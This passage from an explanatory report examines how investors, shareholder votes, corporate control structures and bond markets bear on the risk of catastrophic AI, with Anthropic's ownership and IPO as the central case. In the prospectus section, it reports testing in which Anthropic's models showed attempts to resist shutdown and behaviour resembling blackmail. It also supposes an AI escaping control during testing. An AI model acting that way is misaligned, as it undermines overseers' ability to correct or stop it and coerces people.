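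Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested too, on the advice of Holden Karnofsky, who then helped direct Moskovitz's philanthropy. Tallinn has described Moskovitz's policy as similar to his own.

None of them decided purely out of self-interest, and Dai's refusal was expensive. When he described it in 2025, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. At that valuation, $10,000 invested in the first round would have been worth $1.7 million, ignoring dilution. A selfish investor who had foreseen this and valued their life at $10 million would have refused only if refusing cut their own chance of dying by at least about 17 percentage points.

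Critics of Tallinn's reasoning have mostly argued that Anthropic needed more than his money. One wrote that many of its early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it, and that this endorsement made up a large part of the company's value. If the whole safety community had refused to support it, Anthropic might have struggled to hire. The same critic thought that early investors matter much more than later ones, and that owning shares makes it harder to criticise a company or support regulation that would hurt it.

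Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real concern and said it had made him hesitate. He thought it plausible that naming such investors had helped Anthropic recruit, but he wasn't sure. He also accepted that people in his position should consider what would happen if everyone like them followed the same policy. Still, when he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest, he didn't find it obviously better.

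Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX soon bought $500 million of non-voting shares in the company, a much larger sum. FTX isn't ideal evidence, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, belonged to the effective altruism movement, like many of the other early supporters, and he might have joined if the whole movement had refused to invest. But venture capitalists would still have been a source of money. In Tallinn's experience, they almost never worry that a start-up might do more harm than good, including AI start-ups.

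The critics have a better case about recruitment, since skilled researchers who cared about safety were harder to replace than money. Even so, it isn't clear that the world would have been safer if those researchers had refused to join. Tallinn believes Anthropic's founders wanted investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early plans. If he had refused and the company had gone ahead with ordinary investors, it might have become just as capable but been under more pressure to make money.

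Tallinn acknowledges that his own plan also has a weakness. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so an investor may be unable to turn them into donations in time if dangerous AI arrives soon. Anthropic's public listing should eventually make selling easier for its early backers, but it came years after they invested.

### Whether a safer company can displace the others

Investors could also fund a careful company in the hope that it will keep careless ones out of the market. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans models this strategy and concludes that it can't work. He was responding to the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back.

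The model's assumptions favor the careful company. It assumes that AGI is possible, that a safe version can be made cheaply, and that some funders will accept lower profits to get it. The company they fund wants as few people as possible to use "unrestricted" AGI, the harmful kind, but it has to cover its costs. Its rivals want only profit. Some customers will pay extra for an unrestricted product, while others don't care which they get.

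As an invented example, suppose there are 100 million customers and serving them costs nothing once the AGI exists. Each would pay $10 a month for safe AGI. For an unrestricted version, 40 million would pay $30 a month, another 40 million would pay $18, and the remaining 20 million would still pay $10.

A for-profit company with no competitors would sell the unrestricted version for $30 and the safe one for $10, earning $1.8 billion a month. A safe company with no competitors could earn only $1 billion. The for-profit company can therefore justify spending nearly twice as much to develop AGI first, and Gans predicts in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* that it will win the race.

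If the safe company reached the market first anyway, it might keep its rival out, because the rival would earn less against a competitor and might not recover its development costs. But if the rival still found it worthwhile to enter, competition could make things worse.

| Monthly price of safe AGI from the safe company | Rival's best price for unrestricted AGI | People using unrestricted AGI |
|---|---|---|
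| No safe company | $30 | 40 million |
| $8 | $16 | 80 million |
| $5 | $13 | 80 million |
| Free | $20 | 40 million |
| Customers receive just over $20 | No price works | None |

Without competition, the for-profit company keeps its unrestricted version expensive because customers who don't buy it will buy its safe one instead. Once another company takes those safe sales, the for-profit company has more to gain from selling the unrestricted version cheaply to more people. In the example, if the safe company charges $5 or $8, the number of people using the dangerous product doubles. If it gives its product away, the number returns to its original level. To get everyone to switch, it has to pay 100 million customers more than $20 a month each, or over $2 billion a month.

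This is what Gans means when he writes that a socially minded company could minimise unrestricted AGI only at "a prohibitive financial cost". The 2023 version, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, went slightly further and concluded that such a company would have neither the incentive nor the ability to minimise it. Gans thinks that if competition is inevitable, the safe company does best not to try very hard to win, and might at most delay the others. He concludes that lasting safety would probably require a global project run by governments.

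The result depends on unrestricted AGI earning more than safe AGI. If customers in the example wouldn't pay extra for it, both companies could earn $1 billion a month and neither would have an advantage in the race. Customers might prefer the safe version, as some of Anthropic's business customers seem to. A law that made unrestricted AGI expensive to sell would have a similar effect.

The funders Gans describes could also drop the requirement to break even. A foundation prepared to lose money could outspend a for-profit company for a while, though few could lose $2 billion a month for long.

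The model assumes that the for-profit company can raise whatever its future sales would justify, so it can't show whether investors would replace money that others withheld. It also measures harm by how many people use the unrestricted product, which fits an AI that helps criminals better than one that escapes control while its developers are still testing it. If an AI escaped during testing, the product's price wouldn't matter, and a delay, which Gans treats as a minor consolation, might be the main thing that withholding money could achieve.

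## Whether shareholders can change an AI company's decisions

Investors who dislike what a company does can refuse to own its shares, or they can own shares and use them to press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. Voice includes voting for directors, putting proposals to the annual meeting and talking to managers in private. Exit has little effect on a company that can find other buyers for its shares, so investors' influence over AI companies depends largely on voice, and they have very little of it at most of the leading developers.

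### Why a vote can do more than a sale

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two responses in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, companies choose between a process that harms outsiders and a cleaner one that earns less. Investors care mainly about themselves but may give some weight to other people's losses.

Suppose Alder Dyes has 1,000 shareholders with one share and one vote each. A cleaner process would cost the company $50,000 and spare the fish farm $100,000 of damage. A shareholder who imagines casting the deciding vote would see that the cleaner process costs them $50 and gives everyone else a total of about $50,000, after subtracting the other shareholders' losses. They would vote for it if they cared about a stranger's dollar even a thousandth as much as their own.

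Selling the share does much less, because the buyer is probably someone who doesn't mind the harm. Alder will switch only if so many people shun its shares that becoming clean would raise the company's value by more than the $50,000 it costs. As some dirty companies switch, unconcerned investors have fewer dirty shares to absorb, so the discount on those shares shrinks and the remaining companies have less reason to switch.

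Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about others, while exit does so only if everyone cares a good deal. If most investors are entirely selfish, they vote for the dirty process. A boycott by the minority then achieves more than voting, though usually still not enough.

Although this seems to rule out voice for self-interested investors, they can have a reason to vote for caution because extinction would kill them too, as in the earlier example of a $100 million test for hidden dangers. They would not have this reason if all the victims were strangers.

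Large shareholders are harder to persuade to vote for precautions, even when their own lives are at stake, and companies count votes by share rather than by person. Suppose a precaution costs 1% of a company's value and lowers each shareholder's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Someone who values their life at $10 million would vote for it only if they owned less than $100,000 of shares. People who own more than that probably hold most of the shares in any large company.

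### Who controls Anthropic

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of stock, based on the company's filing.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
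| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. If every holder of Class A shares opposed the founders' candidates, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that these shareholders generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote". Selling more shares to the public won't change this, because new stock can't dilute the founders' single Class F share.

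The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Together the seven own roughly a tenth of it, with about 240 million Class A shares each. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing the 50.1%. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, by Zinner's account, but neither has a general vote.

Public shareholders could gain some power in two situations. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide. The Class F share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders are still at the company. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still choose the other four.

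#### The trust

Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. One of its five seats was vacant at the time of the offering. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and choose new trustees without shareholder involvement. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

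The trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy and work mainly through the directors they choose, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). This still gives them considerable power, because four directors can outvote three and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive.

Anthropic kept the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust secret for years, so it was unclear whether anyone could overrule the trust. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently override or abolish it. Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October 2026 filing, and Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' voting stock therefore matters, even though it carries no claim on profit. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic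 IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a rival.

Outside shareholders can sue to make the trustees follow the agreement, but few could meet the conditions. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. If half of them were Class A, a tenth of those would cost about $70 billion at the offering price.

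Investors had slightly more formal power before Anthropic went public. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of voting preferred shares, a class sold to private investors, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Certain new stock issues triggered protections against dilution unless Razavi approved them. The public offering brought in many more shareholders but ended the investors' right to choose a director, because the founders now have the deciding vote on all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

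#### Decisions about dangerous models

Shareholders also have no part in Anthropic's process for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Sharma reports that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final judgement on its risk assessments and the resulting plans.

As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger other developers' systems already pose. That claim is close to Miller's argument that refusing to fund one company achieves little because another will build AGI anyway. A founder could sincerely believe that argument and also profit from it, which is a good reason to have people without shares examine it.

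### Control at the other developers

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at the time. Microsoft owned slightly more, about 27%, but its shares didn't allow it to choose the board.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a little over half of the company's votes in 2025 because their shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, also through ten-vote shares, according to UAO Research (2026), which writes for large diversified investors. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, owns xAI, so xAI's outside investors are now SpaceX shareholders. SpaceX's initial public offering concentrated power with Musk, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

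| Developer | Who decides who sits on the board |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX |

Unequal voting rights are becoming common outside AI as well. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

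Large investors have fought for years against shares with weak or no voting rights, yet they keep buying them. Miller's reasoning about money helps explain why. One small shareholder's vote almost never decides anything, so each buyer gives up very little by accepting a weak vote or none, even though together the buyers give up control of the company.

Investors who accept shares with fewer votes haven't obviously lost money. In Ritter's data, technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control because so many people want to invest, so the difference doesn't show that taking votes away from shareholders improves a business.

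### How shareholders have voted on AI

Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026 shows how a founder's votes can make a proposal look less popular with other shareholders than it is. All ten shareholder proposals failed, and the most popular one on AI governance won only about 27% of the vote, according to UAO Research.

But if Zuckerberg cast his 61% against the proposal, everyone else had only 39%, and the 27% in favour made up about 69% of their votes. If a tenth of the outside shareholders' votes weren't cast, that figure would rise to about 74%. So the proposal probably had a large majority among the shareholders whom Zuckerberg doesn't control.

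The same arithmetic applies to the directors. All twelve won re-election with at least 82% of the vote, but the remaining 18% is 46% of the outside votes, so nearly half of the outside shareholders could have opposed the least popular director. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest single fund in the world, withheld its vote from one director and published its reasons, which could embarrass him but had no chance of removing him.

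Support in 2025 was much lower. AI proposals at Apple, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and the taxi company Lyft won single-digit to low-teens percentages of the vote, according to UAO Research. Majority Action counted eight proposals with over 20% support that year, but it included only votes by independent shareholders. At Meta, 20% of the independent vote is only about 8% of all votes.

Founders' control can't explain every defeat of a shareholder proposal on AI. IBM has no controlling founder and gives each share one vote, yet a proposal there about bias in AI won 2.4% of the vote in April 2026. Giving each share one vote would therefore not be enough to make shareholders restrain AI companies. Some shareholders may think such proposals are badly written, or that managers know better.

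UAO Research cites another reason from the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, who argue that managers of index funds, which hold shares in every company in a market index, have too little incentive to supervise those companies. For example, a manager might charge clients 0.05% a year and hold $10 billion of one company's shares. If pressing that company to change raises its value by 1%, the clients gain $100 million but the manager earns only another $50,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of one analyst. Rival funds with the same shares gain as much without doing the work. Some managers dispute this and point to their meetings with companies, which don't appear in the voting figures.

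Even a winning vote may not force a company to act, since most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory. But ignoring shareholders can be expensive. The Jerusalem Post reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders had been outvoted, but the problem they warned about later cost all of Meta's owners money.

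UAO Research advises large investors to concentrate on companies where a coalition could win, and to publicly criticise directors at the rest. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA have no controlling founder, and they provide much of the money and computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A pension fund with no influence at Anthropic could therefore press Amazon to ask more of Anthropic. Amazon has no general vote there, but it has contracts with Anthropic.

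### Influence without votes

#### The crisis at OpenAI

An investor without votes can still have a large effect on a company, as Microsoft showed at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and no right to be consulted.

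Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to join him. The offer included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Within five days of the dismissal, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

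The board had the legal power to keep Altman out, but it risked being left in charge of a company with almost no staff. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft could give them jobs and computers, and had a licence to OpenAI's technology that would have helped them rebuild its products. OpenAI also needed more money from Microsoft and from other investors, who would notice how it treated its biggest backer. Many employees also had a financial motive, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

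This is strong evidence that control rights alone don't determine a company's decisions. It is weaker evidence that investors can direct an AI company as they please, because Microsoft's offer worked only because it matched what the employees wanted. If Microsoft had wanted OpenAI to slow down, an offer to hire hundreds of its employees for slower work would probably have attracted few of them. Microsoft could have threatened to withhold computing power instead, but OpenAI might then have looked for another supplier.

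The crisis also isn't clear evidence that profit overrode safety. The board didn't present the dismissal as a response to a dangerous model, and its failure to explain the decision made it harder for employees to support the board.

#### Conditions on money

Investors can set conditions before they invest, as SoftBank did when it made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on the company's restructuring. Anthropic's contracts contain similar conditions. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding also depends on milestones. Zinner reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

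All of these conditions reward growth. If holding back a model for further testing made Anthropic miss a revenue target, it might have to wait longer for Google's money. An investor could just as easily make funding depend on passing an outside safety test, which would let it demand caution without a vote. Zinner points out that the existence of such contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

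Some suppliers are also lenders. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, at 9% interest, in place of rent for its chips. New notes would carry 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". A lender cares mostly about repayment, so it might object to reckless spending, but it would also worry about a long pause in sales.

These investors can ask for more when the company needs their money sooner. OpenAI is spending far more than it earns and was still trying to close a funding round in December 2026. Anthropic has more freedom for now. It estimated that it would net about $117 billion from its public offering and the private sale alongside it, enough on its own to cover the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments that Zinner reports fall due in the year from the end of September. But its commitments over the longer term total roughly $900 billion, so it may need investors'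 money again.

### Protection from impatient owners

Shareholders without power can't force a company to be careful or to hurry. Anthropic's founders sought extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. With that protection, a hedge fund that thought Anthropic was wasting money on safety tests couldn't replace the directors with people who would cancel the tests.

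The law gives Anthropic's directors further protection. The company is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Investors with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance these interests. Under Delaware law, however, directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest are usually safe. This makes it hard for shareholders to punish them, whether for delaying a profitable model or for releasing a dangerous one.

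Control by a few people can have opposite effects at different companies, depending on what those people want and how well they judge the danger. At Anthropic, it allows founders who say they fear a catastrophe to give up profit, while at Meta it allowed Zuckerberg to defeat an AI proposal that most of the outside vote probably supported.

Taking away shareholders' votes probably weakens pressure for caution more than pressure for speed. Shareholders who want higher profits can still influence managers they can't dismiss, because those managers care about the share price. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so a falling price makes staff harder to keep. It also reduces the founders' wealth. At the offering price, each of Anthropic's founders had about $20 billion of shares, or about $4 billion after giving away the 80% they have pledged. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's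 benefit* (2026) predicts that new pressure for profit will test the company's commitments, although public shareholders can't outvote its founders.

Shareholders who want an AI company to be cautious for the sake of their own lives cannot rely on its share price to influence managers. If a precaution lowers profits, the share price will usually fall, even if most shareholders want the precaution. They would need to vote for it or persuade the managers directly.

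So far, though, shareholders have used their votes so little to demand caution that losing those votes may not have made much difference. The loss would matter more if the danger became obvious and investors changed their minds. If half of IBM's shareholders decided next year that they wanted stricter limits on AI, its directors would find it hard to ignore them, whereas Zuckerberg could ignore the same demand at Meta for as long as he kept his shares.

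Sharma suggests asking whether a company could afford to delay a model by 90 days. Anthropic's commitments for the year average about $17.4 billion per 90 days, and it could keep selling its existing models during the delay. It therefore has the money to wait, and its shareholders can't stop it from doing so. But on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, which suggests that fear of rivals is now a bigger obstacle to slowing down than its shareholders are.

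An investor with shares in all the rivals might want every one of them to wait. But the founders could outvote that investor at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, as could Musk at SpaceX, and the OpenAI Foundation wouldn't need a vote.

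## Whether investors see the danger and price it

Miller's hypothetical investors know the odds of catastrophe and fund the company anyway. The blogger Peter McCluskey reviewed the book that contains Miller's chapter in Bayesian Investor's *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013). He found the incentives Miller described disturbing, but he wasn't too concerned, because he thought small investors would hardly be aware of a project to build AGI.

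McCluskey pointed out that the company might not publicise the project, or might not be honest about it. Even if it told the truth, investors might not believe it, because its reports would sound much like those of projects that had failed. Small investors very rarely understand new software well enough to distinguish an AGI that would go "foom" (rapidly improve itself) from one that would only make some people rich.

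This would be a problem for Miller's "evil" founder. In the earlier example, the dangerous Plan B returned $7.50 on the dollar and the harmless Plan A returned 75 cents, but only to investors who knew which plan they were buying. Suppose they can't tell and think the two equally likely. By Miller's rule, they would expect $1.36 on the dollar from either plan and fund both. The founder would then raise the same amount with either plan, so investors would neither reward the dangerous choice nor restrain it.

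### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

McCluskey's worry about secrecy is much less warranted now that Anthropic has described the danger at length in its prospectus, the document in which a company explains its business and risks to people buying new shares. The section on risks takes up about 30% of the filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

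The sentence in Anthropic's prospectus that attracted the most attention says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity" if developers don't take appropriate precautions. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) notes that the same section describes how Anthropic's models behaved in testing, including "attempts to resist shutdown" and "behavior resembling blackmail".

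An investor who read all this would know that a catastrophe was possible, but not whether Plan A was more dangerous than Plan B. The famous sentence is about advanced AI in general, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI.

Chakravorti complains that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. The prospectus lists even the company's frank public statements about the dangers of AI as a financial risk, because they could be used against it in court. The company also warned that its views on safety could lead to investigations, or to worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

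The warnings didn't prevent a record sale. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic announced the next day that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

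Small investors of the kind McCluskey had in mind were among the buyers. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the offering for them, which would be about $16 billion of the original $81.3 billion.

| | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 |
| First day's close | $97.17 |
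| Low point in the following week | $73.85 |
| Close on 30 November | $106.45 |
| Highest price on 3 December | $123.18 |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026)). But anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. The shares then fell below the offer price during a wider retreat in technology stocks, before rising by two-thirds in less than two weeks (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026)).

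The warning had been public since 26 October, so it can't explain these swings. The record on 3 December came while investors were weighing news of AI advances that might threaten current cryptography. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that US agencies had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The new evidence that AI might do serious damage evidently didn't deter buyers, perhaps because it also showed how capable AI had become.

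### What investors say about it

In September 2026, after people inside Anthropic said publicly that AI could escape control and destroy humanity, Axios asked analysts and investors whether this bothered them (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, said "No". His meetings don't necessarily cover whether a company might end civilisation.

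Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought investors were focusing on revenue because it had grown so fast. If anything, he saw the danger as good for business, because companies and governments that fear powerful AI would have to buy AI to defend themselves, when such spending used to be optional.

Singh's argument goes further than Miller's, in which investors only ignore the danger. Singh's investors would profit from it, as long as the world survives and customers can still pay. That profit gives a developer a reason to advertise the danger, but less of a reason to create it, since a rival's dangerous model would send customers to the same businesses.

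Paul Kedrosky, himself an investor, said opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that talk of doom would backfire by persuading the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far less about the end of humanity than about an operational or security failure. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after a faulty software update.

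A selfish investor should share Malek's fear, because a failure like CrowdStrike's would leave the investor with less money while money still had value. Shareholders who think like Malek give a developer a financial reason to prevent outages and break-ins. But neither they nor the developer's customers give it a reason to look for dangers that would appear only once nobody could correct the system.

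A handful of people chosen by a journalist can't represent all investors, and their answers have more than one possible explanation. Malek called an operational failure the "more realistic" threat, which suggests that he finds extinction unlikely. Axios, however, ended by saying that investors can do little about the end of civilisation because it is hard to hedge. Someone could believe that and still think extinction quite likely, as Miller's investors do.

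### Why share prices don't settle it

Imagine three people who buy Anthropic shares. One has read the warning and thinks it is nonsense, and another hasn't read it. The third believes there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone, but sees no point in planning a portfolio for that. If they agree about what Anthropic will earn in the futures where money keeps its value, all three will pay the same price for its shares relative to other investments.

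The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show why. In standard finance theory, an asset's price is the average of what it might pay, with each payment weighted by how much investors would value an extra dollar in that future. Call the weight M. It is high in futures where people are poor and low in those where they are rich. After extinction it is zero, and it would also be zero if everybody already had everything they wanted. For two assets that pay X and Y on the same date:

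price of X / price of Y = E[M × X, given M > 0] / E[M × Y, given M > 0]

E is the average over possible futures. Futures in which money is worthless add nothing to either price, so their probability cancels out of the ratio.

Suppose a government bond that will pay $100 next year costs $95, and a share in Alder Dyes costs $90. Everyone then learns that the world has a 10% chance of ending before either pays anything. The bond falls to $85.50 and the share to $81. Both have lost a tenth of their value, so their relative price is unchanged and nobody has a new reason to swap one for the other.

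The drop in both prices is visible in principle, but share prices often move by about 10% for other reasons. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on 30 November.

Share prices are hard to interpret even if AI goes well. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that very fast growth would increase companies' future profits but could also raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $61 now if the interest rate is 5%. If investors came to expect $300 but the rate rose to 20%, that profit would be worth $48 now. A company's shares could therefore fall because investors had become more optimistic about AI.

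### What interest rates could reveal

The danger raised the return on the bond in the Alder example from 5.3% at its old price to 17% at its new one. Miller's reasoning implies that relative prices won't reflect the danger, but his rule leaves out the choice between saving a dollar and spending it, so interest rates still can.

Chow and colleagues built their case on this. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Neither do people who expect to be far richer in ten years, since they will hardly notice the extra money. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, go up. A simplified form of a textbook formula, the Ramsey rule, puts numbers on this:

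real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things sooner, and γ is the measure of risk aversion that Jones used. In the table, impatience is 1% a year and γ is 2.

| What people expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1% growth a year, no danger | 3% |
| 1% growth, with a 1% chance of extinction each year | 4% |
| 5% growth, no danger | 11% |
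| 30% growth, no danger | 61% |

The last row is the growth rate above which Chow and colleagues call an AI transformative. An observer could infer from interest rates like these that savers expected something very unusual, but not whether they expected catastrophe or great prosperity.

The argument depends on a link between growth and interest rates, but earlier research had often found a weak or even negative one. Chow and colleagues thought that much of this research had measured inflation expectations badly. They used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results for 89 countries using professional forecasts of inflation. They acknowledge that the simple comparison between bond rates and later growth shows only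 a correlation, and that its data points overlap. Their tests of how rates responded to changes in growth forecasts and to bursts of valuable patents are better evidence that expected growth pushes rates up.

When Chow and colleagues first posted their argument online in January 2023, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

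Markets could be wrong about extinction for longer than about most things, because self-interested traders have less reason to correct the mistake. Traders who think a company is overpriced can bet against it and profit when others notice. Traders who think everyone is underestimating the danger from AI can bet that interest rates will rise, but they profit only if other investors become frightened before the catastrophe. If that fear comes too late or never comes, they make no money they can use, even if they were right about the danger.

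People who fear a catastrophe may still save much as before, for the futures in which they survive. Chow and colleagues cite research that links savings to the risk of death, but that research can't show how people would respond to a danger to everyone at once.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) accepts that the reasoning is simple but objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If AI only made the things people already buy cheaper, they would soon have enough of them. If it also created new things people badly wanted, such as treatments that reversed ageing, they might save more now to afford them, and interest rates might not rise at all.

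Savers might also compete with each other. Maresca (2025) modelled households that expect their wealth to matter more once AI transforms the economy, and so accept lower returns to own more of it. That model still put upward pressure on interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model in which rates fell to nearly zero even though growth rose from 2% to 11% a year. Maresca therefore advises caution about inferring investors' expectations of AI from bonds.

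### How bonds respond to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi studied how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, so they didn't have to decide what level is normal. They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracked US government bond yields around each one. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it is repaid.

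Bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The drop began before the release dates, possibly because outsiders had early access to some of the models. Yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater chance of extinction.

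Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the drop could be a coincidence. They measured how yields had moved around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. After adjusting for the number of different bonds they had examined, the p-value for the 15 trading days on either side of a release was 0.039, meaning that changes at least this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance with much confidence.

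The pattern was clearer when the releases were grouped by how forecasts changed around them. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the predicted arrival date of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 (p = 0.007 for the shorter period). Dropping any single release made little difference. Dropping two or three could make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fell.

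Share prices moved much less distinctly. The S&P 500 and NVIDIA's stock mostly moved around the releases as they did around random dates. Stock prices alone therefore give little reason to think the releases changed anyone's view of the future.

#### Whether the fall means less fear

In the simplest model, a fall in yields means that investors see less chance of extinction, see less chance of a world without scarcity, or expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average release would have had to reduce the yearly chance of such an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or expected growth by 0.049 points.

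The first figure, multiplied by 30 releases, comes to 2.93 percentage points. A probability can't fall below zero, so if this explained the whole change, investors must have believed in November 2022 that there was at least a 2.93% chance each year of extinction or unlimited abundance. At that rate, the chance over 20 years would be about 45%. Bond traders are unlikely to have believed this before most of them had heard of ChatGPT.

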